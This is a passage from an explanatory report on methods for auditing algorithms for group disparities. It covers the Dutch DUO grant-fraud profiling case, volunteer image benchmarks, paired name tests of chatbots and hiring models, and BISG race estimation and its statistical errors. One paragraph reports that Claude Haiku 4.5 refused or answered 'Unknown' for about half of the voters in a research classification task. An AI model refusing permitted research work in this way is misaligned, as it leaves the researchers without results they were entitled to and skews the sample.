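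In 2023 journalists reported that of 376 students whom lawyers had helped in disputes with DUO, 367 had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO then hired, gives this figure as the reason for its investigation. The figure covered only students who had found a lawyer, and DUO kept no record of students' origins. The consultancy PwC, working for the education ministry, tried using migration statistics by postcode but could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that investigators had only surnames and assessments to work with.

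DUO then sent its records to Statistics Netherlands. According to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, the records included each student's citizen service number, the three characteristics, the risk category and the outcome of any check or appeal. The office added the countries of birth of the students and their parents. In May 2024 it returned counts for 1,401 groups of students, which Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed. The auditors never learned any individual's origin. The 2014 figures cover every grant recipient on 1 February of that year, so they contain no sampling error.

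| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the algorithm | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students who were born outside Europe, or had a parent who was, were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk rating and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong. In percentage points, the gap in selection rates looks small (roughly 3.2% against 0.5%) because DUO checked only about 1% of students.

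The breakdown by stage showed that the staff's selection added more to the disparity than the algorithm did, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the problem. Even among students whom the algorithm had rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and pointed to possible causes in their instructions, such as the rule that exempted student houses from visits.

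The algorithm's share of the bias came from proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels had such a background, compared with 13.2% at universities. Students living close to their parents were also far more likely to have a non-European background than those living far away. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the algorithm gave older students lower scores, but this did not cancel out the effects of education level and distance.

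In 2019, however, students with a non-European background were rated high risk at 0.9 times the rate of Dutch-origin students. Within this group, the children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among high-risk students, but the algorithm put many students who had migrated themselves, including refugees, in an "unknown" category because DUO did not know their parents' address. Even so, students with a non-European background were selected for checks at 3.6 times the Dutch-origin rate that year.

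The totals could not show whether misuse was more common in one group. According to the published counts, visits found misuse in about 60% of cases involving students with a non-European background and about 16% of the others. Algorithm Audit considered it unsafe to conclude from this that DUO's staff were looking in the right place, because DUO had found misuse mostly where it looked, the auditors could not examine how inspectors conducted the visits, and the random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small for a comparison. The missing information also rules out a proper test of equalised odds, which requires knowing how many students in each group were entitled to their grant.

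Aggregates have other weaknesses. The auditors had to choose the 1,401 groups in advance, and any new question would have required a new request. The office also rounded counts to the nearest ten and did not publish results for groups smaller than ten (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Rounding hardly matters for 42,800 students, but in 2019 DUO selected only about 40 students from the "unknown" category, of whom about 30 had a non-European background. Based on those rounded figures alone, the true share could be anywhere from 57% (25 of 44) to 97% (34 of 35).

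The government had apologised in March 2024, before the figures were available. That October a Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports. The government decided to reverse every penalty resulting from the risk-based checks. In the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the education minister accepted that the state was liable for damages. DUO is to offer €500 to about 12,000 people who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who were both visited and penalised. The minister expected this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

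DUO has chosen students for checks at random since June 2023. It wants to build a new risk model, but the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that DUO still lacks enough clean data on past checks to validate one. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination has advised the government to give up data-driven profiling in public services.

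### When no statistics office will help

DUO is a public agency whose records include a national identity number. Most companies have no such number and no right to a statistics office's help. For these companies, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022) explores data intermediaries, third parties that enable organisations to share data responsibly. techUK's *The future of ethical data sharing* describes how an intermediary might collect and manage demographic data for several organisations. A bank could then send the intermediary coded decisions and get back approval rates by group.

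The public seems fairly open to this. In the *Demographic Data Study*, a majority said they would be comfortable giving demographic data to a third party for fairness checks. Noticeably fewer were comfortable with the usual alternative, in which an organisation predicts their characteristics from data it already has. The most popular arrangement was giving their age group to a consumer rights organisation, without their names and with control over the data, to help test an NHS diagnostic tool. The least popular was giving their sexuality, in identifiable form, to a large technology company to check targeted advertising.

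The idea has developed slowly. The Centre published its main report in June 2023, and the government was still calling for evidence on data intermediaries in 2025 (TUC, *Data intermediaries*, 2025). An intermediary that relies on consent also has the same problem as a survey, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. In the EU, it would need its own legal basis, since Article 4a covers only providers and deployers.

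A company can also combine its own records with public census tables without linking any individuals. For example, the lender can combine its approval rates by district with census figures on each district's ethnic make-up. The simplest method assumes that the model approves both groups at the same rate within each district, which can produce large errors. If the model approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B in both districts of the earlier example, it approves 64% of people in the North and 46% in the South. Assigning each district's average to everyone who lives there gives approval rates of 60.4% for group A and 49.6% for group B, a gap of about 11 points instead of the true 30.

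*Beyond Internal Data* drops that assumption. It works out every combination of the two datasets that fits the known totals and averages the resulting disparities. Across 25,000 simulated audits, the average error in the difference between groups was close to zero, but the standard deviation of the error was 15 percentage points, so a bank that runs only one audit could get an estimate that is far off. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, far fewer than a real credit model uses.

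### Testing on volunteers

Developers of face detectors and other image systems can test their models on volunteers who have never used the product. They ask the volunteers to describe themselves, then compare the model's errors across the groups the volunteers name.

Sony AI released such a test set, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts it with image collections that developers have scraped from the internet, mostly without consent or payment. According to Particle.news' *Sony AI Releases Consent-Based Global Image Benchmark to Audit Bias*, FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 paid participants from 81 countries, who can have their pictures removed. In tests with FHIBE, some vision models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and some gave stereotyped answers about people's occupations.

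Self-description avoids the errors in many older image sets that came from annotators guessing a stranger's race or sex from a photograph. Nature Asia reports that FHIBE has more self-reported information than the 27 datasets its creators compared it with, although they acknowledged that it was difficult and expensive to make. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that FHIBE also tests for differences in cameras and surroundings, such as lighting. A developer can therefore check whether an apparent gap between groups is due to lighting.

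A company's actual users may differ from the volunteers in these respects. For example, a face-recognition login might fail on 2% of pictures taken in good light and 10% of those taken in poor light, whoever is in them. If both groups of volunteers have the same mix of lighting, the test will show no disparity. But if 20% of group A's real logins happen in poor light and 60% of group B's do, perhaps because more of group B work nights, the login will fail 3.6% of the time for group A and 6.8% of the time for group B.

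FHIBE is also small. A group that makes up 5% of its participants has about 100 people, far short of the 750 in the survey calculation. Having about five pictures of each person only partly makes up for this, because a model that fails on one picture of someone is likely to fail on the others. FHIBE's categories may also differ from the ones an organization needs. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, asked participants for their ancestry by world region and allowed several answers, which a US employer could not easily convert into the racial categories that its regulators use.

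Volunteers are less useful to lenders. A lender could run volunteers' financial details through its credit model and compare approval rates, but people who answer an advertisement differ from people who apply for loans, and the lender would not learn whether the volunteers would have repaid a loan.

### Changing only the name

The last method does not require group labels. The tester submits the same application twice, changing only a signal of group membership, such as the name, and checks whether the result changes. Because everything else is identical, that signal must have caused any consistent difference.

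Economists tested employers this way long before anyone tested models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Résumés with typically white names got callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for typically Black names.

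A model is easier to test than an employer because it can judge the same file under two names. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 loan applications, each once under a group A name and once under a group B name. The model approves both versions of 540 applications and refuses both versions of 420. It approves 30 only under the group A name and 10 only under the group B name. The approval rates are therefore 57% for group A and 55% for group B, and the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the tester had instead compared 1,000 applications from group A with 1,000 different ones from group B, the margin would have been about 4.4 points, too wide to detect a 2-point difference.

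A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some pairs would differ even if both versions carried the same name. The tester therefore needs repeated runs, including some with the name unchanged, to know how much variation to expect by chance.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) applied the method to ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name across conversations. Earlier work had mostly examined fairness to third parties, such as job candidates whom a model ranks. OpenAI examined fairness to the user, reasoning that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. The researchers varied the name and had another language model compare the responses, looking for harmful stereotypes. These appeared in about one in 1,000 cases on average and about one in 100 in the worst case.

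Tests of hiring decisions have found larger effects, though not always in the same direction. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than comparable candidates, enough to change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in minimal tests but failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

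Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so we should not assume that either result applies to a current system. The studies' disagreement over Black candidates is more useful because it suggests that the wording of the task can matter as much as the model. An employer should test the exact prompt it uses for hiring, with its own job descriptions.

Names are also imperfect signals. *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021) tested the chatbot BlenderBot by having it talk to a speaker who gave various names. When the speaker was called Prince, the chatbot often asked about the musician Prince Rogers Nelson, and the name Martha prompted an odd reply in capital letters. Neither reaction had much to do with race or sex. Names can also suggest age or social class, so a tester should use many names for each group and check that no single name accounts for the result.

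A model can show no difference in a name test and still treat groups unequally in practice. The lender that decided only by district approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B, but changing the name on an application would never have changed its decision. The paired test would therefore show a gap of zero when the true gap was 60 points. If the tester also moved the applicant from North to South, every decision would flip and the gap would be 100 points. Each result correctly measures the effect of what the tester changed, but neither measures the disparity among real applicants, which depends on how many people in each group live in each district.

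Paired tests are therefore better at detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact. DUO's algorithm never used students' names, so swapping them would not have changed any risk score, even in the year it rated students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin.

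## Estimating race from names and addresses

US lenders usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which requires only each applicant's surname and address. Health researchers developed the method to study disparities in medical care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained its own version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

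### How BISG works

BISG uses two public tables from the US census. One lists every surname held by at least 100 people, with the share of its holders who reported each race or ethnicity. For example, 73% of people named Smith are white and 22% are Black. The other table counts the members of each group in every small area of the country. For each applicant, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Look up the surname to get P(r|s), the probability of race r given surname s.
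2. Match the address to a census area g, usually a group of neighbouring blocks, and calculate P(g|r), the share of all Americans of race r who live there.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each race, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

The last step is Bayes' rule:

P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) P(g|r) / Σ P(r′|s) P(g|r′), where the sum runs over all races r′.

Here is an invented case with three groups.

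| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Share of the group's US population living in the area | 1 millionth | 4 millionths | 1 millionth |
| Product, in millionths | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| Divided by the total of 2.05 | 29% | 68% | 2% |

The 68% is higher than the percentage of Black people among those with the surname (35%) or among the area's adults (about 35%). (With the 2010 census totals, the area would have about 157 white adults, 110 Black adults and 50 others.) Black people make up only 12% of all US adults, so the surname and the address each make it more likely that this person is Black, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

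The formula assumes that surname and place are independent given race, meaning that once we know someone's race, knowing their surname doesn't help us predict where they live. The CFPB pointed out that the estimates would be less accurate if Black people named Jones preferred to live in a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people and other people named Jones did. Broad categories make such problems more likely. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the census category "Asian" combines people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and other origins, and that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than others in the category to live in the eastern US.

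BISG also assumes that census demographics apply to the people in the lender's files. The CFPB noted that 14% of US adults were Hispanic in 2010 but only 7% of mortgage applicants were.

### How well BISG identifies each group

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 people who had applied for mortgages in 2011 and 2012 and reported their race or ethnicity. Three measures of its performance are easy to confuse:

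- **Calibration** is how closely the probabilities match reality. If BISG is well calibrated, 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% probability of being Black are Black.
- **Precision** is the share of the people labelled Black who are Black.
- **Recall** is the share of Black people whom the method labels Black.

To calculate precision and recall, the analyst must first turn probabilities into labels, for example by labelling everyone whose probability is at least 80%. The CFPB's counts give these results for that cut-off.

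| Group | Applicants who reported it | Applicants labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 143,432 | 97% | 88% |
| Black | 11,871 | 5,210 | 89% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 8,314 | 87% | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 7,411 | 85% | 73% |
| Native American | 248 | 6 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Overall accuracy would not show how many Black applicants the method misses. The method correctly labels 96% of applicants as "Black" or "not Black", but it misses 61% of the Black applicants. Labelling nobody Black would be correct for the 94% of applicants who were not Black. Lowering the cut-off to 50% would raise recall for Black applicants to 60% and reduce precision to 73%, but accuracy would still be 96%.

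No reasonable cut-off works for Native American or multiracial applicants. BISG gave 238 of the 248 Native American applicants a probability below 10% of being Native American, and 682 of the 741 multiracial applicants a probability below 10% of being multiracial. A lender therefore cannot use BISG to audit how its model treats either group.

Calibration was better, but the probabilities added up to 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the true number. The CFPB says this is likely because Black people made up a smaller share of mortgage applicants than of the general population.

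Voter files allow much larger tests because some southern states record voters' self-reported race. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, tested a version of BISG that also used party registration. This version misclassified about 15% of voters in Florida and North Carolina, but it missed about a third of the Black voters in each state and over 99% of voters in the "other" category.

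Estimates that use first names still misclassify many people. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, a study of car-insurance premiums, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used first names to classify 1.85 million North Carolina voters by race. They report 73.9% "accuracy" for Black voters, but this figure is precision, the share of voters classified as Black who were Black. Their counts show that recall, the share of Black voters who were classified as Black, was 65%.

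Despite these errors, BISG is more accurate than using a surname or address alone. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared several such methods on mortgage data and found that BISG best predicted applicants' self-reported race.

### Whom it misclassifies

BISG's error rates vary with race and neighborhood income. Argyle and Barber found that it misclassified about half of Black voters in areas with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of those in the wealthiest areas. It misclassified white voters most often in the poorest areas.

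Many Black and white Americans share surnames, such as Johnson and Brown, so BISG relies heavily on the address to tell them apart. It therefore tends to misclassify people whose neighbours are mostly of another race. Suppose the person in the worked case moves to an area that holds four millionths of the white population and one millionth of each other group. The products become 2.40 for white, 0.35 for Black and 0.05 for everyone else, and the probability of being Black falls from 68% to 12.5%. This is a particular problem for lenders, because Black applicants in wealthy areas are probably among those their models are most likely to approve.

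Marriage causes errors too. Women change their surnames much more often than men do, and an Asian American woman who takes the surname Smith when she marries is assigned the race probabilities for that surname. Argyle and Barber found that minority women were especially difficult to classify correctly.

### What the variants repair

Several variants of BISG fix specific weaknesses. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each product by P(f|r), the share of people of race r who have first name f. If the first name of the person in the worked case is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, the products become 0.60, 4.20 and 0.05, and the probability of being Black rises from 68% to 87%. Appel, Borden and colleagues report in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing* that the largest gains in the original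 validation were for Black people. BIFSG also assumes that first names are independent of surname and place given race.

A fully Bayesian version of BISG, called fBISG, accounts for errors in census counts. The published tables often show zero members of a group in a block where some live, because of undercounting, people moving house, and noise that the Census Bureau adds to protect privacy. BISG multiplies by a probability based on these counts, so a zero count for Hispanic residents gives everyone in the block a zero probability of being Hispanic, even someone named Hernandez. fBISG treats the counts as uncertain measurements, so a zero count no longer rules a group out.

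fBISG also adds names from the voter files of six southern states, because the census list leaves out rare surnames. According to Appel and colleagues, the list covers 97% of Black Americans but only 86% of Asian Americans. The CFPB dropped people whose surnames were not on the list, and so lost about 12% of its original sample.

Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, address the independence assumption. They use voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place, then adjust the estimates until they match those counts and other known totals. The method requires data on the population in question, which a lender may not have.

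Machine-learned models can use more information than a name and an address. Argyle and Barber trained a model on Florida voters using BISG's probabilities and personal and neighbourhood characteristics, and gave more weight to errors about minorities. In North Carolina, the model reduced the share of Black voters missed from 34% to 27%, while the share of white voters missed rose from 7% to 8%.

Other models process a name letter by letter, so they can handle names that aren't on any list. In *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), one such model, pyethnicity, correctly classified 78.5% of about 18,000 North Carolina voters, compared with 73.8% for BISG. But models trained on American voters can do badly elsewhere. The accuracy of another letter-by-letter model, rethnicity, fell from 74% on the voters to 56% on a deliberately difficult sample of political scientists from around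 the world.

### Language models as name classifiers

A language model can classify names without a census table because its training text includes many names alongside information about the people who have them. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models a voter's full name and county and asked for a single racial category. In a Florida sample with 2,500 voters from each of four groups, Gemini 3.0 Flash was correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for BISG with first and middle names. It identified 82% of Black voters, compared with 67% for BISG. The equal group sizes probably put BISG at a disadvantage, since its census figures reflect a mostly white population.

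Results depend heavily on the model. Dasanaike tested 35 models at their lowest reasoning settings, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG with first and middle names in all four states. More reasoning sometimes made the results much worse. At a high setting, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a racially balanced sample as white.

Pipal and colleagues are more sceptical, mainly because some models decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters and was right about 89% of those. For the rest, it mostly refused or answered "Unknown". If the unlabelled voters count as missed, it identified 17% of Black voters. When pyethnicity was limited to the most confident half of its predictions, it was right 94% of the time, so much of Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping hard names.

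Missing labels were also related to age. The Black voters for whom Haiku returned "Unknown" averaged 55 years old, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so dropping unlabelled people would make the sample of Black voters too young.

A lender that uses a hosted model must also send its customers' names to another company, which it can avoid by running an open model on its own machines. Dasanaike found that, with reasoning switched on, two open DeepSeek models came within one percentage point of BISG with first and middle names in every state.

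Single labels from a language model are less useful than probabilities, but the model's probabilities may be poorly calibrated. In Florida, GPT-4o's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 16 points on average, compared with 10 for BISG. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) uses a language model only to list typical surnames for each group. The method uses these lists to sort similar names into clusters, then estimates how common each cluster is in each group from where the names occur.

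In the earlier example, the North district is 80% group A and the South district is 80% group B. Suppose that 1.8% of people in the North and 4.2% in the South have a name from a certain cluster. If x is the share of group A with these names and y is the share of group B, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.8% and 0.2x + 0.8y = 4.2%. The only solution is x = 1% and y = 5%, so the names are five times as common in group B as in group A.

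Geography can therefore correct a misleading list. For example, the model put "Lee" on its list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. In tests on US voter files, the method was about as accurate and well calibrated as BISG, without needing a table of surnames by race. It still assumes that names and places are independent within each group.

### Sex, skin tone and other countries

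First names predict sex well in some populations. The CFPB estimates sex from the Social Security Administration's records of baby names. In Pipal and colleagues' mostly Western sample of political scientists, each of the five tools matched a human coder for about 97% or more of the people it labelled.

Inferring sex from Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet is much harder, because men and women share many of them. Pipal and colleagues tested 10,000 such names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Even a tool that assigned each name its more common sex would have classified only 80% of the people correctly. They also cite a survey of about 20,000 scholars in which the best tool misclassified 43% of Chinese women.

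Auditors of image systems often rate apparent skin tone instead of estimating race. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru rated photographs of 1,270 members of parliament on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. The commercial systems they tested misclassified the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Skin tone suits these audits because it can directly affect how a camera system performs, but it is a poor substitute for race because it varies widely within racial groups and lighting can change how it looks in a photograph.

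BISG is hard to use in Europe because few countries publish surnames by ethnicity, and some, such as France, do not ask about ethnicity in the census. British researchers have built name classifiers such as Onomap and Ethnicity Estimator. These can recognise many South Asian names, but they have trouble identifying Black Caribbean people, many of whom have the same names as white British people.

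Language models have the same limitation when groups share names. When Dasanaike asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to identify the religious sect of Lebanese voters, it was right for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34% of Greek Catholics. Names and addresses contain almost no information about disability or sexual orientation.

### The objection to inferring race

Some people object that assigning a race to someone who has not disclosed it is itself a harm. The person may have chosen not to answer, or may reject the category that the method assigns. A method also misclassifies anyone it has no category for. In the survey of scholars, every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents.

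One reply is that an audit needs group totals, which an analyst can calculate without assigning anyone to a group. The person in the worked case counts as 0.68 of a Black applicant, 0.29 of a white applicant and 0.02 of an applicant from another group. The CFPB used the probabilities this way. Using probabilities can also make the totals more accurate. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every Florida voter to the most likely group, they overestimated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities instead underestimated it by 1.4 points.

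Using probabilities instead of labels is a good answer to the complaint about false labels, but a weaker one to the complaint about privacy. A 98% probability in a customer's file reveals almost as much as a label, and EU law is likely to treat it as special category data. The lender can reduce this risk by calculating the probabilities only for the audit, keeping the group totals and deleting the rest. The argument fails if the lender uses the probabilities to make decisions about individuals, because it is then treating them according to a race it has assigned to them.

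## Measuring a disparity with estimated labels, and how the result goes wrong

Once a lender has race probabilities for each applicant, it can estimate approval rates by group in two ways. The thresholded estimator puts an applicant in a group if the probability for that group reaches a cut-off, such as 80%. It drops anyone who doesn't reach the cut-off for any group, then compares approval rates as if the labels were true. The weighted estimator counts both applicants and approvals in proportion to the probabilities, so approving someone with a 68% probability of being Black adds 0.68 to the count of Black approvals. Both estimates can be much too high or much too low, even when every probability is correct.

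### An example with two cells

Suppose 1,000 people, all Black or white, apply for loans from two census areas, cell H and cell L. The lender's only proxy for an applicant's race is their cell.

| | Black | White | Total | Probability of being Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell H | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80% |
| Cell L | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 | |

With any cut-off from 50% to 80%, the thresholded estimator labels everyone in cell H Black and everyone in cell L white.

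Suppose first that the lender approves 50% of applicants in cell H and 70% in cell L, regardless of race. It then approves 136 of the 240 Black applicants (80 in H and 56 in L), or 56.7%, and 524 of the 760 white applicants, or about 69%. The true gap is 12.3 points. The weighted estimator also gives 12.3 points, because it counts 80% of the 100 approvals in H and 10% of the 560 in L as approvals of Black applicants, for a total of 136. The thresholded estimator compares the two cells' approval rates and gives 20 points.

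Suppose the lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants, wherever they live, so the true gap is 20 points. The approval rate is 54% in cell H (108 of 200) and 68% in cell L (544 of 800), so the thresholded estimate is 14 points. The weighted estimator assigns 80% of the 108 approvals and 10% of the 544 to Black applicants, for a total of 140.8. The estimated approval rates are then 58.7% for Black applicants and 67.3% for white applicants, a gap of 8.6 points.

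In a third case, the lender approves fewer people in cell H but favours Black applicants over their white neighbours by 10 points. Both estimators then exaggerate the gap.

| What approval depends on | True gap | Weighted estimate | Thresholded estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cell (H 50%, L 70%) | 12.3 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Only race (Black 50%, white 70%) | 20.0 | 8.6 | 14.0 |
| Both (H: Black 50%, white 40%; L: Black 80%, white 70%) | 8.4 | 14.1 | 23.0 |

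The direction of the error therefore depends on why the outcomes differ, and the lender's own files may not show why. In the second case, the lender sees approval rates of 54% in H and 68% in L. It would see the same rates if it had approved all races equally often within H and within L, but the true gap would then be 8.6 points instead of 20.

### The source of each error

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed the weighted estimator and derived its error. Let Z be the proxy information (here, the cell), and let Y be 1 if the lender approves the applicant and 0 if not. Let B be 1 if the applicant is Black and 0 if not, and let p(Z) be the probability of being Black given Z. With many applicants, the weighted approval rate for Black applicants approaches

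E[p(Z) Y] / P(B = 1) = E[p(Z) E(Y | Z)] / P(B = 1).

The true approval rate is

E[B Y] / P(B = 1) = E[E(B Y | Z)] / P(B = 1).

The covariance of B and Y among people with the same Z is E(B Y | Z) − p(Z) E(Y | Z). Subtracting the true rate from the weighted rate therefore leaves

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(B, Y | Z)] / P(B = 1).

The error in a group's estimated approval rate is the average covariance of outcome and race, given the proxy information, divided by the group's share of all applicants, with the sign reversed. With two groups, the covariance within a cell is p(1 − p) times the difference in approval rates, Black minus white. When only race matters, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.032 in cell H and 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.018 in cell L. The average over all 1,000 applicants is −0.0208. Dividing by the Black share of 0.24 and reversing the sign gives +8.7 points, so the weighted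 estimator puts the Black approval rate at 58.7% instead of 50%. The same calculation shows that the estimated white rate is 2.7 points too low, so the estimated gap is 11.4 points too small.

If Black and white applicants in the same cell have equal approval rates, the covariance is zero and so is the error. This can happen even if the overall gap is large, as in the first case. But the proof assumes that the probabilities are correct. The CFPB's probabilities overcounted Black mortgage applicants by 20%, and such mistakes add a separate error.

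The thresholded estimator has two sources of error: the people it wrongly puts in a group and the members it misses. Chen and colleagues' formula for two groups simplifies to

error = (1 − precision) × (W − C) − (1 − recall) × (M − C),

where C is the approval rate of the people it labels correctly, W that of the people it wrongly includes, and M that of the members it misses. In the example, precision for Black applicants is 80% (160 of 200) and recall is 67% (160 of 240). When only the cell matters, the 40 white people in cell H do no harm, because they have the same approval rate as their Black neighbours. But the estimator misses the 80 Black people in cell L, whose approval rate is 20 points higher, and this makes the Black rate 6.7 points too low. When only race matters, missing those 80 people does no harm, but including the 40 white people makes the Black rate 4 points too high. The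 two errors can partly cancel, so a thresholded estimate is sometimes close to the truth by luck.

To compare true-positive rates, as equalised odds requires, the lender would apply either estimator only to people who would repay. It would then need the probability of each race among repayers with a given surname and address, but BISG gives the probability among everyone with that surname and address. If repayment rates differ by race within that group, the weights are wrong.

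### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. The public data had no surnames, so they estimated race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated them.

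Both errors are consistent with the formulas. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which makes the weighted estimate too low. Black and Hispanic applicants who lived among people of their own group also had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. The thresholded estimator mostly misses those who lived elsewhere, so it exaggerates the gap.

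The result also depended on the cut-off. Raising it from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse, and the estimator dropped 63% of applicants instead of 6.5%. With a stricter cut-off, the labels are more often right, but the people who remain are increasingly those in the most segregated places, and their outcomes are not typical of their group. The low cut-off did better here only because opposing errors happened to offset each other, so Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is best.

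For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas, the weighted estimator was nearly right, and the thresholded estimator could err in either direction.

### Regressions on assigned race

Many audits use regression because it can control for legitimate factors such as age. Colorado's draft test for life insurers works this way. The analyst assigns each person a race, then estimates how much each group's outcomes differ from white people's after controlling for those factors. Without controls, the result is the difference between the average outcomes of people labelled Black and people labelled white.

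Xin and colleagues studied what happens when some of those labels are wrong. They summarise the errors in a confusion matrix, which counts how many people of each true race receive each label. If the people who get a wrong label are typical of their true group, each coefficient is a mixture of the true group effects:

coefficient for label j = Σ (share of people labelled j whose true race is k) × (effect for race k), summed over all races k.

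They tested this on the 1.85 million North Carolina voters described earlier, whose assigned labels missed 35% of Black voters. They gave each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium quoted for their ZIP code, age group and sex, assuming a standard driver with a clean record and good credit. They then compared the premium gaps by reported race with the gaps by assigned race.

The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, before any controls. The "mixing alone" column gives the gap that the confusion matrix would produce if the errors were otherwise random.

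| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The $1.71 for Black voters follows from the matrix. Of the 379,681 people labelled Black, 280,480 were Black and 82,036 were white, so the average effect for that label is about $2.08 above the true white level instead of $2.66. The 1.3 million people labelled white included 140,072 Black voters, who, together with misclassified voters from other groups, raise that label's average by about $0.37. Subtracting $0.37 from $2.08 gives $1.71.

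Yet the actual regression on proxy race gave a gap of $3.42, 29% more than the true gap. The errors followed the racial make-up of each ZIP code, and Xin and colleagues found that they were correlated with the part of the premium that race did not explain. In this dataset, two people of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code always have the same premium, whatever their race, so the situation closely resembles the first case in the two-cell table, in which thresholding also exaggerates the gap. Proxy race still overstated the gap after controlling for age and sex ($3.26, compared with $2.55 using reported race) and after adding local income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27, compared with $1.74).

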